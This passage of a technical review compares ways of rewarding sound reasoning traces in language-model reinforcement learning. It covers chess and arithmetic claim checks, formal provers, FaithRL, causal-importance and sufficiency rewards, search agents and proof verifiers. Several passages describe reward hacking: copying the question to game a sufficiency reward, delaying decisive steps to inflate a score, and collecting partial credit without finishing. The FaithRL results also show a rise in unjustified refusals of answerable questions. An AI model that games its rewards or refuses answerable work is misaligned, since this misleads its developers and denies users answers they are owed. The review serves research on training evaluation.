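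Checking arithmetic with a calculator doesn't show whether the model chose the right calculation. If a problem requires multiplying 5 by 8 and the model adds them to get 13, the arithmetic is correct and the step still earns credit. Similarly, in chess, every statement about a move can be true even if the trace leaves out the opponent's best reply.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a fixed format and a source of truth for every type of claim. Someone has to decide in advance which claims matter, and anything else the model writes goes unchecked. Chess and school arithmetic meet these requirements unusually well. A legal argument or a historical explanation may have a correct conclusion, but no engine can score its intermediate judgments.

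### Guidelines and formal logic as sources of truth

Some professional work already follows a fixed sequence of questions. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, use the example of judging how vulnerable a clinical trial is to bias. Official guidelines set out questions about matters such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments, and a decision tree turns the answers into a low, moderate or high risk. Their verifiable process reward models give credit at each step for asking the right question and for answering it correctly, and further credit for the right final rating:

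$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( w_t^{\text{n}} s_t^{\text{n}} + w_t^{\text{l}} s_t^{\text{l}} \right) + r_{\text{label}}.$$

The score $s_t^{\text{n}}$ is for the question asked at step $t$, $s_t^{\text{l}}$ is for the answer to it, and the $w$ terms are fixed weights. Despite the name, no learned model computes these scores.

With Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO, the step rewards raised accuracy on the CochraneForest test set from 81.5% to 87.9%. The F1 score, averaged with equal weight for each risk rating, rose from 70.2 to 76.7. Accuracy rose less on two other test sets, by 2.1 and 3.9 points. Unlike in chess, supervising the steps improved the answers, perhaps because the decision tree ties each final rating closely to the steps before it.

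The check is an exact comparison, but the reference answers for the steps came from another language model, Llama 3.1 405B. If that model misread a trial, the reward would reinforce the misreading. Pronesti and colleagues checked its labels against human judgment, but "verifiable" here means that a rule can compare two labels, a weaker guarantee than a chess engine or a calculator provides.

A formal prover can check a reasoning step without a reference answer. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, used such checks to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles. When the model was asked to write full proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, few of them ran, and those that did often consisted of a single automatic command unrelated to the model's reasoning. The researchers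 instead had the model write a short record beside each step in ordinary language, giving the new conclusion in logical notation, the rule it used and up to four earlier statements the conclusion depends on. A prover then tests each conclusion as a small separate problem.

A response with a correct answer earns 1 if every step passes the prover and 0.3 if any step fails. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. If all eight responses in a group have correct answers but only four pass the prover, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. An answer-only reward would give all eight an advantage of zero.

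On the hard puzzles in the ProverQA dataset, accuracy was 91.3% with the answer reward and 93.0% with the prover. The share of responses with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, according to the judge gpt-oss-120b, was 22.0% with the answer reward and 76.1% with the prover. So about a quarter of the correct answers had sound reasoning with the answer reward, compared with about four fifths with the prover. For the untrained model, the figure was about a fifth, so the answer reward doubled accuracy but improved the reasoning only a little. There was little incentive to reason better because the researchers had removed puzzles whose answer was "uncertain", which left only true and false and made lucky guesses easy.

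The method also worked on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight people, one more than in any training puzzle, 47.9% of responses were correct and sound with the answer reward, compared with 80.9% with the prover.

The prover checks only the formal record, so a response can get full marks even if its explanation is wrong or incomplete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which may explain part of the remaining gap between accuracy and soundness.

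*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies similar checks to agents, models that carry out long, multi-step tasks. Its method scores only intermediate products that a separate verifier can test, not the agent's reasoning. The agent keeps that credit even if it never submits a valid final answer. This helps on tasks where success is rare, but if the final result carries too little weight, it could also teach an agent to collect partial credit instead of finishing the task.

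### Steps supported by evidence

*FaithRL* deals with questions whose answers require facts from several documents. It calls a step faithful if the evidence supports it, whether or not the step reflects how the model reached its answer. Some questions lack a necessary document, and the correct response to those is "I don't know".

The reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it answered a fraction $x_0$ of questions correctly and a fraction $y_0$ wrongly, then

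$$r = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a correct answer or a justified refusal,} \\ 0 & \text{for refusing a question it could have answered,} \\ -x_0 & \text{for a wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

On MuSiQue, the dataset used for training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong. With these figures, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.163 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.592. If the documents contain the answer, attempting it has a positive expected reward only when the model has more than a 78% chance of being right, whereas an answer-only reward would make any guess worthwhile.

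The method judges the steps by splitting the trace into sentences and giving each one to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, along with a short list of the facts needed to answer the question. For a question about when the writer of a certain song died, the list would include the facts that Freddie Mercury wrote it and that he died in 1991. A sentence counts as supported only if it makes a meaningful assertion that matches one of these facts or follows directly from it. Plans and restatements of the question do not count. The model can make mistakes, but comparing a sentence with a list of facts is much easier than deciding whether an argument is sound.

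The result determines how much of the response's advantage $A$ each step receives. The update multiplies the advantage of every token in the step by

$$M = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and the step is supported,} \\ 1 & \text{if } A \le 0 \text{ and the step is unsupported,} \\ \alpha & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, which gave the best results, unsupported steps get no credit when the answer is right, and supported steps get no penalty when it is wrong. For example, suppose a trace has three steps and only the second is unsupported. If the response has an advantage of +1, the steps get +1, 0 and +1. If it has an advantage of −1, they get 0, −1 and 0.

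However, the rule only filters advantages that the answers have already produced. It never discourages an unsupported step in a successful response, and it has no effect when every response in a group is correct, whereas the prover-based reward still provides a signal.

During training on MuSiQue, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Because the method trains the model to pass this check, the increase partly reflects how well the model learned what the checker accepts. The table compares FaithRL with GRPO on the MuSiQue test set, where a justified refusal counts as correct.

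| Model and training | Correct | Wrong answer | Unjustified refusal on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 79.4% | 15.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FaithRL | 75.7% | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 79.7% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FaithRL | 80.0% | 8.8% | 22.3% |

FaithRL sharply reduced wrong answers, but largely because the models refused more often. On answerable questions, the Qwen model's accuracy was 54.2% with FaithRL and 65.9% with GRPO. Giving fewer correct answers to avoid wrong ones may be worthwhile in medicine but not in a quiz.

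Averaged over three test sets, Qwen trained with GRPO alone was correct 82.8% of the time and wrong 14.4%. Adding only the step credit reduced these figures to 77.8% and 12.0%, and adding only the reward for refusing reduced them to 79.8% and 8.8%. With both, the model was correct 82.4% of the time and wrong 7.3%. Most of the fall in wrong answers came from the reward for refusing, and the step credit helped recover the accuracy lost when that reward was used alone.

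Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. On GSM8K, which neither model had trained on, the FaithRL model got 86.9% right and the GRPO model 72.3%. In their correct answers, 79.5% of the FaithRL model's steps matched the reference solution, compared with 72.7% of the GRPO model's. The comparison does not include the untrained model, so it is unclear whether FaithRL improved mathematical performance or only harmed it less than GRPO did.

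FaithRL used about 14% more GPU time than GRPO. It also needs a list of the required facts for every training question, which is a greater obstacle. It assumes that each question has only one such list. This is reasonable for questions built by chaining facts together, but a mathematics problem may have several good solutions, and a checker given only one could mark the others as unsupported.

### Teaching the model to use its trace

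None of these methods directly rewards the model for relying on what it writes. Yu and colleagues tried two ways to raise causal importance (CIR) and sufficiency (SR), which they had found to be low after answer-only training.

The first was to fine-tune the model on expert traces before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, including small sudoku puzzles and matrix rotation, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. It was then trained as usual with the answer reward. The table shows approximate final scores.

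| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with more of them. Two or eight examples were enough to stop the decline. The scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, so the same answer reward that had made one model's traces worse improved those of another model that started with better traces.

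Expert traces also contain methods for solving the tasks, which probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. This makes it hard to separate the effect of relying on written reasoning from the effect of learning a better procedure.

The second remedy needs no expert traces. Yu and colleagues added one of their two metrics to the reward for each response:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \, \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta \, \text{CIR}.$$

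To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points in the trace instead of after every token. Both metrics rose above their levels under the answer reward, and rewarding one generally improved the other. The study shows these changes as curves and gives few exact numbers. The best weights were $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, and final accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training. Three more runs with the CIR reward ended at about the same accuracy, although the answer-only model learned faster early on. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks the model could hardly solve, because it provides no information about the task.

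A model could try to exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, because the verifier would then receive the question both times and give the same answer. Yu and colleagues therefore created a stricter test, SR−, which removes both the answer and paraphrases of the question from the trace. Scores on this test also rose, so copying cannot explain the whole improvement. However, a very vague trace can still pass.

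A model could increase its CIR reward by postponing the decisive step, since late jumps in confidence raise the score. Both formulas add the bonus to wrong answers as well as right ones, so a wrong answer with a fully sufficient trace gets the same reward as a right answer with an insufficient one.

The paper's example traces show that a more useful trace can still be wrong. A model trained with the SR reward had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It calculated that each of two patterns needed ten swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the counts were equal. A model trained with the CIR reward wrote that the hexadecimal number 0x2 is 8 in decimal, when it is 2. Both traces contain concrete steps that a reader can follow to a conclusion, which is what these rewards encourage.

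*GRPO-VPS* also tracks the model's confidence along the trace, but it measures confidence in the correct answer instead of the answer the model gives. Its signal is closer to the labels in *Math-Shepherd*, because a step scores well if it makes the correct answer more likely. Despite its name, the method does not check claims as Kim and colleagues do.

### True claims, supported steps and dependent answers

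These methods establish different things about a trace, and a perfect score on any of them still leaves something open.

| Method | What a perfect score establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The selected claims are true, and the answer agrees with them | Whether the trace omits a necessary step |
| Pronesti and colleagues | The answers to the guideline questions match the reference labels | Whether the labels are right |
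| Chen and colleagues | Each formal conclusion follows from the statements it cites | Whether the explanation in words matches the formal record |
| FaithRL | The checker found support for every step in the listed facts | Whether the model used those steps to reach its answer |
| CIR reward | The answer became likely only as the model wrote the trace | Whether the steps are true |
| SR reward | A reader reaches the same answer with or without the question | Whether the steps are true, and whether the model used them |

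The trace that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes shows how much these differences matter. An arithmetic check would accept it because 16/64 does equal 1/4. A prover that tests only whether this equation holds would also accept it, even though the trace never gives a valid reason for the equation. The trace is sufficient, and if the model relied on it, it is also causally important. Comparing each step with a reference solution would probably catch the error, because no sound solution crosses out digits this way, but it might also reject a correct method that the reference solution doesn't use.

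A checker without a reference solution could catch the error only by testing the rule on other fractions, such as 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Kim et al. and Yu et al. show that a reward can make answers depend more on the trace. For a model that cancels digits, such a reward would only make its answers depend more on the false rule.

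## What trajectory supervision adds once accuracy has risen

An answer-only reward can raise accuracy a great deal by itself, so the practical case for supervising traces depends on what the supervision adds. It might raise accuracy further, or leave accuracy unchanged but give more of the correct answers a sound trace. It might also help a model with problems unlike its training questions, or allow training on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing proofs.

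The first two benefits are easy to confuse because both increase the share of responses that have a correct answer and a sound trace. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its correct answers have sound traces, that share is 45%. It rises to 48% if either accuracy increases to 64% or the proportion of correct answers with sound traces increases to 80%. Only the increase in accuracy helps someone who needs just the answers.

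### Accuracy and trace quality side by side

Each row of the table compares a model trained with trajectory supervision and an answer reward with one trained on the answer reward alone.

| Study and supervision | Model | Accuracy change | Trace-quality change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, ranking by a judge | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | +2.3 points | Correct but inconsistent responses fell from 6.2% to 1.2% of the total |
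| Ye and colleagues, filtering with a PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.8 points | Flawed traces fell from 8% to 6% of correct responses |
| Kim and colleagues, checked chess claims | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 points | Consistency rose from 72% to 98% |
| Kim and colleagues, checked chess claims | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +0.4 points | Consistency rose from 31% to 99% |
| Kim and colleagues, checked arithmetic | Qwen3-0.6B | +0.3 points | Correct arithmetic steps rose from 66% to 91% |
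| Yu and colleagues, CIR or SR reward | Qwen2.5-3B | About zero | CIR and SR both rose |

The accuracy gains are small, and most of the improvements in traces are much larger. The last column mixes different properties, so it can't be used to determine which method works best.

Much of the improvement in consistency comes from avoiding the decline seen under the answer reward. Before any reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of the vision-language model's responses were correct but inconsistent. The answer reward raised that share by 4.5 points. Ranking brought it down by 5.0 points, to only 0.5 points below where it started. The chess models were also about 96% to 98% consistent before reinforcement learning. The arithmetic result is different, because only 64% of steps were correct at the start.

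Several of these tests also resemble the training reward. Jia and colleagues used language-model judges both to rank traces during training and to test their consistency afterwards, and Kim and colleagues rewarded the same kinds of claims they later measured. Ye and colleagues used Claude, which played no part in training, to look for flaws, and found a modest improvement.

In their one comparison with outside judges, Kim and colleagues matched chess models for accuracy and had GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the traces from 1 to 5. At about 51% accuracy, Qwen3-8B scored 2.6 overall after training on answers alone and 3.4 with checked claims. At 54%, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 2.3 and 3.3. However, only the models with checked claims had first imitated structured traces, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

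Chess accuracy counts only the single best move, so it may slightly understate how much checking claims improves play. Checking claims also raised the models' Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength, by an estimated 36 and 74 points. A 74-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 60% against the weaker player.

### Where the 7.3-point gain came from

In Jia and colleagues' experiment, ranking raised the share of correct and consistent responses by 7.3 points over the answer reward. The gain splits exactly into two parts:

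$$\underbrace{54.7-47.4}_{7.3} = \underbrace{(55.9-53.6)}_{2.3\text{ from accuracy}} + \underbrace{(6.2-1.2)}_{5.0\text{ from consistency}}.$$

About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from fewer contradictions. The same calculation for the judge's individual scores gives 0.2 points from accuracy and 4.7 from consistency. The PRM lost 4.5 points of accuracy and gained 3.9 through consistency, which left it 0.6 points behind the answer-only run.

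The split describes totals and does not track individual questions. A question could get a correct but inconsistent response in one run and a wrong response in the other, while a different question moved from wrong to correct.

The gain also varied across the five benchmarks, from 2.6 points on MMMU-Pro, a broad test of college-level knowledge, to 12.0 on WeMath, a mathematics test. A larger model might need less trajectory supervision. In a separate comparison using the answer reward, the 7-billion-parameter model started with fewer contradictions in the reasoning behind its correct answers than a 3-billion-parameter model did, but these contradictions became more common in both models during training.

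### The cost of the extra signal

Supervising traces takes computation that developers could spend on more answer-only training. Jia and colleagues trained every run for two passes through the same data, with eight responses per question, but supervising the traces also required computation for the judge. Ranking the responses takes one call to the judge per question, compared with eight for scoring them individually.

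Ye and colleagues estimate the cost of a run as

$$\text{cost} = \text{sampling} + 3 \times \text{training} + \text{PRM scoring}.$$

Suppose that generating a response and scoring it each take one unit of compute, and training on it takes three. In the table's comparison, GRPO samples four responses per question and trains on all of them, which takes 16 units. PROF, the filtering method, samples and scores eight but trains on four, which takes 28.

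In Ye and colleagues' matched test, GRPO and PROF both sampled 16 responses, but PROF trained on only eight. Under the same assumptions, GRPO took 64 units and PROF took 56. PROF still scored almost two points higher, and its gains were largest on questions that the base model had never solved. Ye and colleagues suggest that easier questions have shorter solutions with fewer flaws, so the filter has less to remove.

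Their experiment with RAFT++, a method that trains only on correct responses, shows why this control matters. The average score was 35.3 with four responses per question and 37.8 with eight. Sampling eight and using the PRM to choose four raised it to 39.3. About 2.5 points of the 4.0-point gain therefore came from sampling more responses, and 1.5 from the filter.

But more answer-only training would not always close the gap. In the vision-language experiment, the answer-only model's share of correct and consistent responses had already started to fall, so extra steps might have lowered it further.

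### Search agents that use what they find

*Beyond Correctness: Rewarding Faithful Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both more accurate answers and better reasoning traces in search agents, models that alternate between reasoning, searching Wikipedia and reading the results. The paper uses "faithfulness" for several links in this process, including whether the reasoning after a search properly uses the retrieved text and whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning.

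The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO using their method, VERITAS, which adds a small reward for using the retrieved text, with a weight of 0.05 compared with 1 for a correct answer. The score for using the text comes from a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained to reproduce labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives averages over seven question-answering datasets.

| Reward | Accuracy | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Answer appears in reasoning |
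|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Answer and format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Answer and use of retrieved text | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |

The format reward slightly improved accuracy but made the traces much worse. The model often ran one search after another without discussing what it had found, and it tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

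The same reward model scored the use of retrieved text in training and in this test, so that column may exaggerate the improvement. The last column is better evidence, because this version of VERITAS did not reward what it measures. The accuracy gain also looks stable, since three repeated runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%.

Results for individual datasets give little support to Xu and colleagues' conclusion that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers. On Natural Questions, use of the retrieved text rose from 76% to 93%, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose by 4.2 points, although use of the retrieved text rose by only half a point. The extra reward seems to have improved accuracy in some other way, at least on 2WikiMultihopQA.

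### When supervision begins

Each comparison in the first table uses the same starting model for reinforcement learning with an answer reward alone and with trajectory supervision added. The results show the value of trajectory supervision on top of an answer reward, but not whether it would help if developers introduced it only after answer-only training had converged.

Trajectory supervision that starts late can still provide a signal by ranking the traces when every answer in a group is correct and the answer reward gives none. But by then the model may no longer produce good traces to reward. Suppose it always simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, but divides by the common factor in only 5% of its traces and crosses out the sixes in the rest. A group of eight traces then contains at least one valid trace about 34% of the time. If the valid share has fallen to 0.5%, this happens only about 4% of the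 time.

Xu and colleagues' search experiment comes close to testing a late start for trajectory supervision. They used the answer reward alone for one pass through the training data, then phased in the reward for using retrieved text over half a pass. Accuracy ended at 44.7%, compared with 43.3% when they applied both rewards from the beginning. But the early start produced better traces, with a 76.6% rate of proper use of retrieved text, compared with 69.7% for the late start.

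They suspect that an early process reward discourages exploration and leads the model to exploit the reward. The model that received the process reward late also had less time to learn from it, which could explain its lower score. Answer-only training may not have converged after one pass through the data, so the experiment supports delaying supervision but does not show whether supervision can correct flaws that remain after answer-only training has converged.

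Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, use the opposite order. Their first stage rewards the model only for filling in formulas or theorem names removed from existing solutions and for putting shuffled solution steps back in order. The second stage is ordinary GRPO with an answer-only reward.

For a solution with $n$ steps, the reward for reordering is

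$$r_{\text{order}} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of steps in the wrong position}}{n}.$$

If the model swaps two of six steps, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. If it moves the first step to the end but keeps the others in order, it scores 0 because every step is in the wrong position. The reward can therefore heavily penalise a nearly correct order. It may also penalise a valid alternative order when two steps are independent.

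Compared with GRPO alone, the two-stage method raised average Pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks from 26.8% to 28.9% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 43.7% to 44.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The paper emphasises relative gains, which look larger. Its 36% improvement for Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025, for example, is a rise from 2.0% to 2.8%.

With smaller training sets, the two-stage method helped mainly when the model had several attempts at each problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, Pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 11.1% with either this method or GRPO alone, but Pass@8 was 31.8% with the two-stage method and 28.7% with GRPO alone.

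The study equalized only the sampling budget at test time, so the extra training in the first stage may explain some of the gain. The first stage also used 20,000 exercises, including proofs, while the second used 5,000 calculation problems. The results suggest that practice with solution steps can prepare a model for answer-only training. Because the tests measured only answers, they do not show whether the model's own reasoning traces became sounder.

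### Perfect training scores and poor generalisation

A model's training accuracy can also rise without the model learning much that helps on new problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and an answer-only reward on as few as eight questions. They considered training saturated once the average reward reached 99% of its maximum. The table shows the results for mathematics.

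| Model | Steps to saturation | MATH-500 gain by saturation | Science gain by saturation | Best later change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 points | +10.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 points | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 points | +3.9 points | −1.9 points |

Llama learned the training questions fastest and gained least on the tests. But saturation speed only roughly predicts test gains, since the general Qwen model saturated sooner than the mathematics model and still gained slightly more on MATH-500.

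The researchers call a response faithful if its trace is consistent with the answer and contains the information needed to justify it. This measure is closer to validity and consistency than to faithfulness in the strict sense. A language model judged whether responses met the definition. In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's had traces that met it, although Llama's responses were more varied.

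Rahman and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, and their interpretation is supported by an experiment in which they replaced some of the stored answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost as fast with heavily corrupted labels as with clean ones. Its test performance suffered once half the labels were wrong, whereas the Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong.

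Llama again gained least on science questions, even though the share of supported answers was high for all the models, so unsupported reasoning does not explain every case. Across mathematics, science and graph problems, the variety of responses with supporting traces predicted gains better than the share of supported answers did. A model may need more than one sound approach to learn from.

To address the problem before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on about 43,500 mathematics questions, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions alone. Only fine-tuning on traces increased the share of supported answers, delayed saturation and allowed the model to improve on test questions after training on just eight examples. The best results came from combining the traces with further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

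With 70% of the labels wrong, the model needed the further pre-training as well as the traces. The model also learned methods for solving problems from the traces, so better support for answers may not have caused the improvement. This is good evidence for giving a weak model examples of reasoning before answer-only training, but only indirect evidence for rewarding traces during that training.

### Proofs without an answer key

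When a question asks for a proof of a statement, an answer-only reward has nothing to check, because the question already gives the statement. Supervising the argument is then worth more than a few points of accuracy.

DeepSeekMath-V2, the 2025 model from Shao and colleagues, learned from scores for whole proofs. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that asked for proofs. For a sample of model-written attempts, experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned to predict these scores. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, its reward is

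$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times (1-|s'-s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The last factor comes from the second model that checks whether the verifier's criticisms are real. Because the factors are multiplied, a verifier that gives a correct score but invents criticisms can receive a reward of zero.

The proof-writing model also has to assess its own proof. If both parts have the right format, its reward is

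$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ is the model's own score for it. A flawless proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model gives an accurate account of its faults, and nothing if the model claims that it is correct. This gives the model a reason to look for errors before it submits a proof.

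As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore generated many analyses of each new proof and had the checking model assess any reported flaws. If the model confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws in any analysis, the proof received a score of 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

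For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 73.8% of the points at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

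These results show that a learned verifier can support training on difficult proofs. How much the verifier adds is unclear, because Shao and colleagues do not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained only on final answers, and the large search at test time also contributed to the results.

Repeated checks make a missed error less likely but cannot rule it out. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier could not detect that kind of flaw at all, more analyses would not help.

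### How a formal proof checks every step

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle avoid this uncertainty by checking proofs that the model writes in a formal language. As Shao and colleagues point out, a proof that compiles is guaranteed to be correct. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The reward for a formal proof can be as simple as an answer-only reward: 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. But unlike a final answer such as 1/4, a formal proof contains the whole argument, and the proof-checking program accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the steps already established.

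Suppose a proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 relies on a general rule that matching digits cancel. The program would require a proof of that rule, which doesn't exist because the rule is false. If $v$, $a$ and $b$ described formal proofs instead of traces, $b$ would be zero because an invalid proof never passes.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone translates the original problem incorrectly, the model may prove the wrong theorem. Learning can still be slow, because a pass-or-fail reward doesn't identify the step that failed.

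The guarantee does not cover the trace either. Before writing its formal proof, a model may reason at length in ordinary language. It could write that 16/64 equals 1/4 because the sixes cancel, then submit a valid proof that uses a built-in arithmetic command. The proof would earn the full reward despite the invalid reasoning in the trace.

DeepSeekMath-V2 has the same gap, because its verifier scores the final written solution and not the reasoning before it. A mathematician who only needs a proof can ignore that reasoning, but an auditor who wants to know how the model found the proof has no more assurance about the reasoning than after ordinary answer-only training.
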